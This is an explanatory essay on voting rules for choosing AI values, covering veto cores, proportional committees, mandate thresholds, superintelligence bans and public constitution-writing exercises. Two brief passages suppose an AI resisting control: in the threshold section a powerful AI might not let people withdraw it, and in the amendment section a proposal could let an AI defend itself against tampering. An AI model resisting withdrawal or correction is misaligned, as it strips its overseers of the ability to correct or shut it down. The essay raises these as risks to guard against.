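When people approve their top two, each outcome has 60 approvals, enough to pass even a two-thirds test. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core still rejects all three, because each outcome has a bloc of 30 that disapproves of it and ranks it last. That bloc is half the size of the group that approves, and the limit is a third.

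Minority protection can therefore override a supermajority. Suppose everyone initially approves of all three outcomes, and then 23 of the 30 people who rank A last withdraw their approval of it. Sixty-seven of the 90 voters, or 74 per cent, still approve of A, but the 23 can block it. This power to block also gives people a reason to exaggerate their disapproval. Dong and colleagues assume that voters answer honestly, and leave incentives for later work.

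If the ballot includes D, a compromise that all 90 people rank second, and everyone approves their top two options, D has 90 approvals and nobody can block it. A, B and C have 30 approvals each and fail. Every test except the Disapproval Smith set can therefore choose D without comparing majorities. The Disapproval Smith set uses pairwise comparisons, and the Smith set also contains only D.

### What the tests accept in practice

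Dong and colleagues applied these tests to five datasets. In one, people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could flag any of them as unacceptable. The others cover computer-generated electorates, surveys held alongside political elections, priorities for kidney transplants, and the Moral Machine, an online experiment about which lives a self-driving car should spare. The table counts the cases in which a test accepted at least one outcome it arguably should have rejected.

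| Dataset | Cases | Disapproval Veto Core accepted an outcome with under half the voters' approval | Majority approval accepted an outcome that a minority could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Computer-generated electorates | 600 | 347 | 115 |
| Political elections | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney transplants | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core made neither mistake in any dataset, as the theory guarantees, but it often accepted outcomes when better ones were available. In 175 of the 319 cases with AI answers, at least one answer had everybody's approval, but in 132 of those the test also accepted an answer that somebody objected to. Applying the disapproval Smith set to the outcomes that survive the weighted vetoes removes these extra answers.

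For each case, Dong and colleagues took the accepted outcome with the fewest approvals. The next table gives the median support for these outcomes across cases.

| Dataset | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core | With the Smith set added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 71% | 80% | 100% |
| Computer-generated electorates | 48% | 60% | 65% |
| Political elections | 4% | 59% | 62% |
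| Kidney transplants | 8% | 51% | 96% |
| Moral Machine | 28% | 61% | 100% |

The 100 per cent figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. An AI answer counted as approved unless somebody flagged it, so approval may only mean that nobody found it unacceptable. The 137 voters in the Moral Machine data are countries, each with a single set of estimated preferences, which hides any disagreement among their citizens. The kidney data come from the stated priorities of 301 people, but a formula turned those priorities into approvals of imaginary patients.

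The political surveys asked people directly which candidates they approved of. None of the nine cases had a candidate with unanimous approval, and the median of 62 per cent falls short of two-thirds. Nine cases are very few, and because many of these voters ranked only their favourites, the results may partly reflect how the surveys collected preferences.

Dong and colleagues leave open whether a natural version of the Approval-Weighted Veto Core could guarantee two-thirds approval. Tripling everyone's veto under the Disapproval Veto Core would reach that level, but a tenth of the voters could then rule out 30 per cent of the options. Even doubling the vetoes, which guarantees approval by half, can let an outcome gain consent because more people who disapprove of it join the electorate. The group that was blocking it becomes a smaller share of the total. Dong and colleagues found outcomes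 open to this effect in 56 of the 60 kidney cases. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoids it because new opponents do not change the number of people who approve.

Organisers who want both protections could require an outcome to have two-thirds approval and to survive the weighted vetoes. Fewer outcomes would pass, and sometimes none would. In the original cycle with two approvals per voter, for example, A, B and C would all meet the two-thirds requirement, but the vetoes would eliminate all three.

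Approval is closer to endorsement than survival is, because it requires people to say they accept an outcome. But people can accept an outcome without preferring it to the others on the list. If two-thirds approval were the only requirement, A, B and C would all pass, even though each loses to another by 60 votes to 30.

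## One outcome for everyone, or several

A, B and C form a cycle only when everyone has to live with the same outcome. Suppose each is a way of life, and each bloc of 30 can live under its first choice. If people care only about how they themselves live, this division beats A by 60 votes to none, because those who rank A first are indifferent and everyone else gains. It beats B and C by the same margin. On a ballot of those four options, the division is a supermajority winner at a threshold of 60.

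A vote can also select several things that apply to everybody, such as the principles in a chatbot's constitution. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests using such votes for individual replies. A voting rule would pick a few answers that together reflect what people want, and the chatbot would list them all in its reply.

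### Each group's share of the places

Suppose voters fill k places, and each voter marks the options they approve. Theorists call the selected set a *committee*, even when the options are principles rather than people. A group with at least ℓ/k of the voters may claim ℓ places, and it blocks the committee if it can name ℓ options such that every member approves more of those than of the k options in the committee. The *committee core* contains every committee that no group can block. Pierczyński and Skowron (2021) sum up the idea in *Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* by saying that 70 per cent of the voters should be able to decide 70 per cent of the places.

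For example, 90 voters choose six principles for an AI, so every 15 voters may claim one principle. They form three blocs, and each bloc approves only its own six proposals.

| Bloc | Places if the most approved principles win | Places in the committee core |
|---|---|---|
| 45 voters | 6 | 3 |
| 30 voters | 0 | 2 |
| 15 voters | 0 | 1 |

If the six most approved principles win, the bloc of 30 can block the result by claiming two places, which gives its members two principles they approve instead of none. Any bloc with less than its share can object in the same way, so the only stable split gives the blocs three, two and one places. The largest bloc would need 60 voters to claim a fourth. Combining blocs doesn't help, because they approve no principles in common.

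The committee core is based only on approvals, so it doesn't reflect how much people hate the other principles. Even if one of the largest bloc's three principles were to persecute the smallest bloc, the committee would still be stable. The principles may also contradict each other. An AI cannot follow both "help with any legal request" and "never help with an abortion" when somebody asks for help getting a legal abortion.

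### Does a stable committee always exist?

When voters can select fractions of options, the economist Duncan Foley's 1970 work implies that a stable choice always exists. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) explains the fractional version with money. Each of the n voters has one dollar, each of the k places costs n/k dollars, and a group can buy any places or fractions of places that its members' dollars cover. A group therefore controls only its own members' share, whereas a large enough coalition could take everything when people divided a fixed stock by vote.

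*The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (2016) applies this to public budgets. If 99 people want to fund one project and one person wants another, the core gives the first project 99 per cent of the money and the second 1 per cent. A rule that made the least satisfied person as well off as possible would split the money equally.

Filling whole places is harder, because each principle must be either selected or left out. Researchers asked in 2016 whether a stable committee always exists, and for years they could prove it only in special cases. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a stable lottery over committees always exists, and proved that a stable committee always exists for three places. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters, 2025) extended the three-place result to eight places, or to any number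 of places with at most 15 options.

In *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025), Berker, Tewolde and colleagues used a computer to search for the ballots that came closest to leaving no stable committee. With three places and up to seven options, there was always a committee for which every potential blocking group fell short of the size it needed by at least a twelfth of the electorate. In 2026, *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Five Voter Types* dealt with electorates that cast at most five kinds of ballot, Goel and colleagues dealt with electorates of up to eight voters, and *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections* dealt with committees of nine places.

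In September 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that every approval election has a stable committee, for any number of voters, options and places. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the proof and the new voting rule during a long session with the three researchers. They first asked for an approximate result, which the model obtained by rounding fractional committees to whole ones. It found the new rule after they repeatedly prompted it to improve that result. The researchers suggested aiming for a property stronger than the core, and rewrote the proofs for human readers. The existence theorem has a computer-checked proof in the language Lean.

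### How the new rule works

The rule builds on *proportional approval voting*, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. Each voter contributes 1 point for the first selected option they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The committee with the most points wins. In the example with three blocs, this method gives the stable split of three, two and one.

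Thiele's method can give a group less than it could claim when groups overlap. Becker and colleagues give an example with four voters and eight places, where any two voters may claim four places. Voters 1 and 2 both approve two options, and each also approves one option that the other doesn't. Voters 3 and 4 both approve the same six other options. Thiele's method may select the two options that voters 1 and 2 share and all six that voters 3 and 4 approve. But voters 1 and 2 could claim four places for the four options they approve between them, which would give each three approved options instead of two.

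The new rule prevents this by giving each voter a budget of 1. Voters divide their budgets between the selected options they approve and a reserve, which must be at least as large as their largest single payment. Each place has a price of n/k. A committee passes if two conditions hold:

- No selected option collects more than the price.
- The supporters of each unselected option together hold less than the price in reserve.

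No group can block a committee that passes. Suppose a group prefers another set of options, and each member keeps paying for the approved options in both sets and spends an amount equal to their whole reserve on each new approved option. Every member approves more options in the new set than in the old one, so the new payments replace every payment the member drops, with at least one left over to match the original reserve. Each member therefore spends at least 1, and the total is at least the size of the group. But no option receives more than the price, and the new ones receive less, so the total is less than the new set costs, and the group is too small to claim that many places.

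With three blocs and six places, the price of a place is 15. Each voter in the largest bloc can pay a quarter of their budget to each of three principles and keep the last quarter, so each principle collects 11.25 and the bloc holds 11.25 in reserve. The corresponding amounts for the two smaller blocs are 10 and 7.5. If the largest bloc had all six places, the bloc of 30 would have its entire budget of 30 in reserve, twice the price of a place.

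Thiele's method in effect makes every voter divide their budget equally among the winners they approve and their reserve. In the example with four voters, each place costs one half, but the two shared options would receive two-thirds each. The new rule forbids this overpayment. It chooses the combination of committee and permitted payments with the highest *harmonic entropy*, a score that is higher when voters approve more of the winners and spread their payments more evenly.

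The winning committee always has a set of payments that passes. If the supporters of an unselected option held at least n/k in reserve, adding that option would raise the score by at least n/k. The committee would then be one member too large, but Becker and colleagues show that it could drop a member while lowering the score by at most n/(k + 1). The swap would therefore raise the score, which is impossible if the committee already had the highest score.

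The payments also guarantee the stronger property, *core+*, which means that no group can block the committee even if voters may join the group with only part of their vote and claim fractions of options. Checking whether a committee is in the ordinary core is computationally hard in general, but a computer can check core+ quickly, and can also find a committee that has it. An organiser could therefore publish the payments as evidence that the result is stable.

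### Why single-outcome votes can still fail

The proof is consistent with the theorems about empty cores because it uses a different kind of ballot and gives groups less power. When the committee has only one place, only the whole electorate is large enough to block. On a larger committee, a group of 60 out of 90 voters may claim two-thirds of the places, but it cannot replace the entire committee.

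Becker and colleagues prove that a stable choice still exists when smaller groups can block, with a group needing only more than ℓ/(k + 1) of the voters to claim ℓ places. With one place, a majority can block an option y if all its members approve some x and not y. But x would then have more approvals than y, so no majority can block the option with the most approvals. Unlike majority preferences based on rankings, approval totals cannot form a cycle.

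Cycles can return when ballots show how much people like each option. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2020) gives an example with six voters that also works with six blocs of 30. Three blocs have the usual cycle among A, B and C, and the other three have the same cycle among X, Y and Z. Each voter gives no value to their last choice or to any option in the other cycle. The 180 voters fill three places, so any group of 60 may claim one.

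No committee with only three places is stable, because at least one cycle has no more than one option on it. If A is the only option selected from its cycle, the 60 voters who prefer C to A can claim a place for C. The same problem arises if B or C is the only one selected. If none of A, B and C is selected, any 60 voters who value the same one can claim a place for it.

If these voters instead approve their top two options, the committee A, X and Y is stable. The 30 voters who rank C first and A second approve of A, which is already on the committee, so they don't join the objection in favour of C. They still prefer C to A, but approval ballots don't record that preference. If people cared much more about one principle than another, a committee could be stable under approval ballots while a large enough group still wanted to replace it.

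The core can also be empty when options have unequal costs. *The core of an approval-based PB instance can be empty* (2023) proves this for votes on public projects when voters' satisfaction depends on how much money their approved projects receive. Skowron (2026), in *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, adapts the new rule to unequal costs and graded preferences. The adapted rule guarantees a slightly weaker form of stability, which allows for a difference of about one option.

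### Several AI systems

People who can choose between AI systems may need only one that suits them. A new system then attracts a voter only if they prefer it to every existing one. In the original cycle, if A and B are both available, only the 30 voters who rank C first would want C instead.

With any finite list of systems and any set of rankings, a few choices are enough to prevent a majority from preferring the same rival to all of them. *A few good choices* (2025) proves that five always suffice. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, set out the proof and limits for other numbers:

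| Systems on offer, if well chosen | Most voters who could prefer any one rival to all of them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 3 | 61.5% |
| 4 | 52.8% |
| 5 | 46.5% |
| 50 | 9.8% |

At a two-thirds threshold, three systems are therefore always enough, even if the list has a thousand options. A single system is always enough only if the list has no more than two options, because in the cycle among A, B and C, exactly two-thirds of voters prefer another option to each one. But some people may still dislike every system on offer, and different groups may want different additions.

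Conitzer and colleagues compare building several AI systems to a group that splits up for dinner when it cannot agree on a restaurant. Organisers could form the groups in advance, for instance by country, or after seeing what people want. Grouping people by their answers makes more sense than grouping them by country if most disagreement is within countries, as many surveys suggest. A group that feels badly served could also pool its resources and build its own system. Berker and colleagues connect this to the core, in which a group may leave with its share of the places. The comparison works less well if a group with a tenth of the resources cannot build a useful system.

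Having several AI systems may also divide people unnecessarily. A national government may need one system for decisions that affect all its citizens, and adopting two could in effect split the country. Systems with different goals may also come into conflict. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it may be best to avoid building systems with competing goals, or at least to design them to make conflict less likely.

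### Trade between value systems

Voting gives mild and strong preferences equal weight, but trade can reflect the difference. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, people who care about the welfare of digital minds might lose a vote on protecting them. But if protection is cheap and most people are nearly indifferent, the minority could pay the majority to provide it.

The gains could be very large if groups want different things. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, and a small minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups can also share resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both blissful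 and wise.

Trade achieves less when each group always wants more resources and has its own exact idea of how to use them. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. For example, two people who each want the universe devoted to worshipping a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

A deal could also be easier to strike now than later. People who want little more than a comfortable life are easy to satisfy today, but once they are extremely rich, they may care mainly about goals that always require more resources. If only a few people hold power by then, many views may have nobody to bargain for them.

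Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whatever Bob does, he is likely to think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Even if people carried out only a few threats, the harm could cancel most of the benefits of trade. If 1 per cent of all resources went into such harm, and Bob thought each unit of harm was 100 times as bad as a unit of benefit was good, he would think the harm outweighed everything achieved with the other 99 per cent.

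Superintelligent AI could make contracts reliable and bargaining easy, but reliable commitments can also make threats more credible. A legal system that prevented threats would help, but Forethought is unsure whether all sides would accept one or whether it would last.

### What people cannot divide

Separate domains work less well when people care how others live. Suppose each of the three blocs lives under its own first choice, and people value their first, second and last choices at 10, 6 and 0, as in the lock-in example. Each person then sees one bloc live under their first choice, one under their second and one under their last.

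If people give half the weight to their own bloc and a quarter to each of the others, they value the division at 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5. They prefer that to having their second choice everywhere, so the division still beats each of A, B and C by 60 votes to 30. If they care about all three blocs equally, the division is worth 5.3, the same as equal rotation, and loses to each single outcome by 60 to 30. The division starts losing when the weight on people's own bloc falls below about 43 per cent.

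People can have good reasons to care about what happens in other domains. A domain might contain children who did not choose its rules, or digital minds that its owner created in order to hurt them. But a general right to interfere would let a majority ban things it considers worthless, even if a minority values them highly. Forethought lists such bans among the ways trade could fail.

Some outcomes are the same for everyone, whatever people care about. If one group builds a superintelligence that kills everybody, the groups that chose not to build one die too. Separate domains also need common rules about borders, weapons and what their AI systems may do to one another. If two-thirds of the world wants to forbid a dangerous experiment and one-third wants to run it, giving the minority a third of the world to run it in does not protect the majority.

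## Designing a mandate: options, threshold, status quo and amendment

Even people who live under separate rules need some rules in common, so at least one vote has to bind everybody. Its organisers must decide which options to offer, how many votes an option needs to pass, what happens if none passes, and how people can change the result later. Any of these decisions can settle the outcome before voting starts.

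### The list of options

If the ballot offered the twelve futures from Tegmark's survey, only a threshold above eleven-twelfths, or 91.7 per cent, would guarantee that at least one was unbeaten. Organisers can lower the safe threshold by shortening the list. With three futures, anything above two-thirds is enough. But whoever removes the other nine can in effect choose the winner. In the cycle among A, B and C, with 90 voters and a threshold of 60, A wins if the organisers leave out C, B wins if they leave out A, and C wins if they leave out B. Whichever option they drop, they can truthfully announce that two-thirds of voters preferred the winner to every alternative on the ballot.

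Opponents of change can also gain power by lengthening the list. If the organisers have promised a threshold that is safe for however many options are listed, opponents can nominate extra ones to push it up. Going from three options to twelve cuts the share of voters needed to block a change from about a third to about a twelfth. Requiring many signatures for each proposal would limit this tactic, but it would favour groups that can afford to collect them.

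### The threshold

A proposal that passes with the minimum number of votes is easy to reverse if the threshold is low and very hard to reverse if it is high. The table assumes that there are 100 voters who are never indifferent and that adoption and repeal have the same threshold.

| Threshold | Supporters who must change their minds before a repeal can pass | Opponents who can stop the proposal in the first place |
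|---|---|---|
| 51 | 2 | 50 |
| 67 | 34 | 34 |
| 75 | 50 | 26 |
| 91 | 82 | 10 |

If amending the values requires 91 votes out of 100, a brief swing in opinion cannot undo the decision. But if the adopted values turn out to have a flaw, ten people who benefit from it can block a correction.

Adoption and repeal can have different thresholds. By Polishchuk's theorem, two options cannot keep replacing each other if their thresholds add up to more than the number of voters. So 100 people could require 67 votes to launch an AI and only 34 to withdraw it. The mandate would then depend on continuing consent, because it would be open to repeal as soon as support fell below 67. The drawback is that 34 people could switch off a system that the other 66 had come to depend on. The rule also works only if people can still withdraw the AI, and a sufficiently powerful one might not let them.

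### What happens if nothing passes

In most votes, rejecting every proposal leaves things roughly as they are. But AI companies keep building more powerful systems while people deliberate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, complains that they do so without "broad public consent". The status quo in a vote on AI could therefore mean at least three things: companies keep building and choose the values themselves, today's systems stay in use but nobody builds stronger ones, or people stop using advanced AI.

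The choice of default can reverse the result even when opinions stay the same. In Bryson Gillette's American survey, 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. If development continues unless two-thirds vote to stop it, 64 per cent is too few to stop it. But if continuing requires a two-thirds vote, development stops, because at most 36 per cent would vote for it.

When development is the default, a high threshold and a long deliberation are less cautious than they sound, because delay gives companies more time to build the system that people are discussing.

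One remedy is to let a simple majority choose the default first. Majority rule is safe for two options, such as "continue" and "stop", and gives neither side an advantage. A second vote could require a supermajority to depart from the default. But if no proposal reached that supermajority, the default would stand even though only a simple majority had chosen it.

### A mandate to refrain

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, would make "stop" the default. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. The signatures show that the proposal has committed supporters, but they don't show how many people oppose it. The statement also doesn't specify how much buy-in is enough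 or who would measure it.

People who want different futures can all vote to wait. If waiting proves to be a mistake, they can vote again later and build the system, whereas a mistaken launch may be permanent. But waiting requires a ban that everyone obeys, and a single developer who breaks it can end the wait for everybody.

Critics of the statement focus on enforcement. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post in favour of the ban, reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's view that a ban would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. One reply was that societies already ban unsafe technologies without such a body. Tegmark compared the statement to early calls to ban child labour, made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to implement. If Ball is right, a mandate for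 the ban includes a mandate to create a powerful enforcer, which some supporters of the ban might reject.

The conditions for lifting the ban matter too. Ball would have stayed silent about a statement that said "never", but objected to "until proven safe" because it was unclear how existing research could continue. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, had assumed the condition was meant to win over people like Ball.

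In Bryson Gillette's survey, 30 per cent wanted a permanent ban on superhuman AI and 66 per cent held more permissive views. If everyone accepted a proof of safety and the whole 66 per cent voted to lift the ban, they would fall just short of a two-thirds threshold and the ban would stay. At a threshold of 60 per cent, the same voters would lift it. A conditional ban that requires "strong public buy-in" to be lifted, without defining the phrase, could therefore become permanent.

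Even if the ban were lifted, the developer would still choose the AI's values unless the ballot said more.

### Voting on a procedure

People who cannot agree on an outcome might agree on how to choose one. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the most powerful AI systems should follow the "will of humanity", defined as everyone's considered preferences over all possible futures. The paper takes no firm position on how to combine those preferences into a decision. In the cycle among A, B and C, knowing every voter's full preferences still doesn't determine a winner, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining them.

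If voters can predict what each rule will produce, they will disagree about rules in the same way. Suppose the 90 voters decide to hold two contests, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. They must choose which pair goes first:

| First contest | Its winner | Second contest | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | A against B | A |
| C against A | C | B against C | B |
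| A against B | A | C against A | C |

Sixty voters prefer the first procedure to the second, 60 prefer the second to the third, and 60 prefer the third to the first.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for agreement on rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Because a general rule covers many future decisions and people cannot know which of them they will win, they have a reason to prefer a rule that is good on the whole, even if they would fight over any single decision. Buchanan and Tullock wanted everyone to consent to the rule because any weaker requirement lets some people impose losses on others, as Barbera and Jackson (2000) explain in *Choosing How to Choose*. The rule could let later decisions pass with less than unanimity, since getting everyone to consent to each one would take too long.

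This argument is weak for a vote that permanently settles an AI's values. People who lose such a vote cannot expect to win a later one, and those who can guess the result have no reason to be impartial about the procedure. The argument is stronger for a procedure that will keep making decisions, such as a council that revises the AI's principles every few years. Even then, a single person could veto the rule.

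### Rules that survive their own amendment

Buchanan and Tullock saw that a rule for choosing rules must also be chosen. Barbera and Jackson therefore study which voting rules would last if people could use each rule to vote on replacing it. In their model, people will vote between the status quo and some change, but don't yet know what the change will be. Each person knows only how likely each voter is to support it, and wants whichever side they end up supporting to win. A rule is the number of votes, s, that a change needs to pass.

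A voter's favourite threshold s depends on how likely they are to support change compared with the other voters. Suppose exactly k people end up supporting the change. A voter wants it to pass if they are more likely than not to be one of those k people, and wants it to fail otherwise. Their favourite s is therefore the smallest k for which they are more likely than not to be a supporter. If everyone is equally likely to support change, everyone prefers simple majority rule, even if that likelihood is very low, because each person is more likely to be in the larger group than the smaller one.

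A rule s is *self-stable* if, for every other rule, fewer than s voters prefer that other rule. Some groups have no self-stable rule. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters:

| Voters | Chance of supporting the change | Favourite rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 2 votes |
| 4 | 3/8 | 3 votes |
| 5 | 3/16 | 4 votes |

Suppose five voters use the same vote requirement for ordinary decisions and for changing the requirement itself. If it is three, the first three voters lower it to two, and voters 4 and 5 then have enough votes to raise it back to three. If it is four, the first four voters lower it to three. All five would abandon a requirement of one or five. The trouble is that when people lower the requirement to make ordinary decisions easier, they also make it easier for their opponents to amend the rule.

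This failure cannot occur if every permitted rule requires at least a majority to make changes, because some rule is then always self-stable. Without that restriction, simple majority rule may not last. In another example, six of ten voters almost always want change and four almost never do. Under majority rule, the six would lower the requirement to four votes. The other four could then raise it to eight, where it would stay because the six don't have enough votes to lower it.

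Most constitutions use a separate, higher threshold for amendments. Barbera and Jackson call such a constitution self-stable if no other rule for ordinary decisions has enough support to pass as an amendment. They prove that every society has a self-stable constitution, because simple majority rule with unanimous amendment always qualifies. Majority rule pleases the most people in every vote, so no other rule can give voters more total satisfaction. Any other rule that helps some people must therefore hurt someone else, who will block the amendment.

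A two-thirds requirement for amendments does not always protect majority rule. In an example from Barbera and Jackson, eleven of sixteen voters almost always want change and five almost never do. The eleven prefer a rule that lets six voters make changes, and because they are more than two-thirds of the group, they can replace majority rule with it.

An amendment threshold below the ordinary one is even worse. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds vote to approve certain school bonds and taxes, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, 53.4 per cent of voters lowered it to 55 per cent. If a two-thirds rule protected an AI's values but a simple majority could amend the rule, the real threshold would be a simple majority.

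Self-stability protects the voting rule, but not the decisions people make under it. In Barbera and Jackson's model, voters compare only two options. With three options, simple majority rule could let A, B and C replace one another forever. Raising the threshold might end the cycle, but the unanimity requirement for amendments could prevent that. And if eight billion people had to agree to every amendment, nobody could correct a mistake in the rule.

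The model also leaves out who sets the agenda, which matters when a decision cannot be undone. In the earlier example of lock-in, 60 of 90 voters made A permanent. An amendment threshold of 61 would have stopped them, but only if the proposal counted as an amendment. It might be presented as an ordinary decision, such as permission for an AI to defend itself against tampering. A constitution meant to keep later votes possible has to apply the amendment threshold to any proposal that would prevent them, whatever it is called.

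### What companies have asked the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited 1,002 American adults to write principles for a chatbot. The participants matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements on Polis, an online platform, and cast 38,252 votes to agree, disagree or pass. Moderators cut the list to 275 statements.

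Software then sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other that did. A statement with 70 per cent support in both groups scores 0.49, while one with 90 per cent in one group and 50 per cent in the other scores 0.45. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution for its Claude models. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723.

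With two groups, that score means at least 72 per cent of each group agreed. By these estimates, every selected statement would have passed a two-thirds approval test among the participants. But nobody voted on the whole list or chose between rival principles, so the process could not identify a supermajority winner or show that no alternative would beat the list.

The researchers indirectly compared the list with the status quo. They trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. Raters talked to both and chose the more helpful or more harmless reply. The largest gap in the ratings corresponds to one model winning about 53 per cent of the time, so neither would reach a 60 per cent threshold. But the raters judged replies, and they might have felt more strongly about the principles.

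Public input still changed the model. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories tested and did equally well at mathematics. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution, and a mandate for a written list is worth less if nobody can check that the AI obeys it.

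The organisers also had considerable control over the agenda. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, merged similar ones and reworded the winners as instructions. They removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution alone could not give the model that ability. That was reasonable for a chatbot, but in a vote on whole futures, whoever judged feasibility would decide which futures people could choose.

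The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes other exercises held the same year on AI risks and policy. One with OpenAI ranked the risks that most concerned Americans, and another advised Taiwan's digital ministry on generative AI.

OpenAI later sought opinions from more countries but kept the final decision. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts that OpenAI had chosen. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Participants were not asked to review the Model Spec itself, so this figure does not measure how many of them endorsed it.

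OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes, which its staff then reviewed. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), participants supported more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI adopted neither. It feared that tailored content would allow large-scale political targeting. Someone who ranks a few replies cannot easily weigh that danger, so OpenAI had a reason to overrule them. But this gives OpenAI a veto, and it did not ask participants whether they accepted the final proposals.

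*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), a follow-up, examined why people preferred some replies. It published about 15,000 criteria that participants in the original study had rated or written for 986 prompts. One version keeps criteria that contradict each other, while another keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt and so tends to reflect the dominant views. When 982 people ranked new replies, they preferred the one that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time. Even a reply written to reflect the dominant views may therefore fall short of a two-thirds majority against a single alternative.

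The public still has no formal power over the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve it. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users can override. OpenAI is less likely to adopt public proposals about the higher-ranking rules, so the public has most influence over the defaults, which users can already change for themselves.

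### A citizens' council

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would choose three AI constitutions. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing, and each new council could keep, amend or replace the previous choices.

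Random selection avoids the low turnout that ended Facebook's experiment with letting users vote on some of its policies. Making adoption a condition of federal contracts avoids a legal problem. McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that the First Amendment protects much of what companies write in these documents, so the government probably cannot dictate their values. As a customer, however, it can refuse to buy models that don't meet its requirements.

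The council would choose from a pool submitted by companies, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would check the submissions for missing components and undue risks, and would probably help write the briefing. Frazier says the center would not select constitutions, but its advice could still determine which ones looked safe enough to choose.

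Frazier does not specify a voting rule. At a two-thirds threshold, some set of three constitutions would always be unbeaten. That guarantee assumes each member can use whichever of the three they like best. But under the proposal, companies would choose, and they might all adopt the same one.

A randomly drawn council of 100 can also land on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. If 60 per cent of the population supported a constitution, the council would give it at least 67 votes about 9 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent supported it, the constitution would fall short about 22 per cent of the time. These errors matter less when another council can correct them two years later. For a permanent decision, organisers would need a much larger sample or a vote of the whole population.
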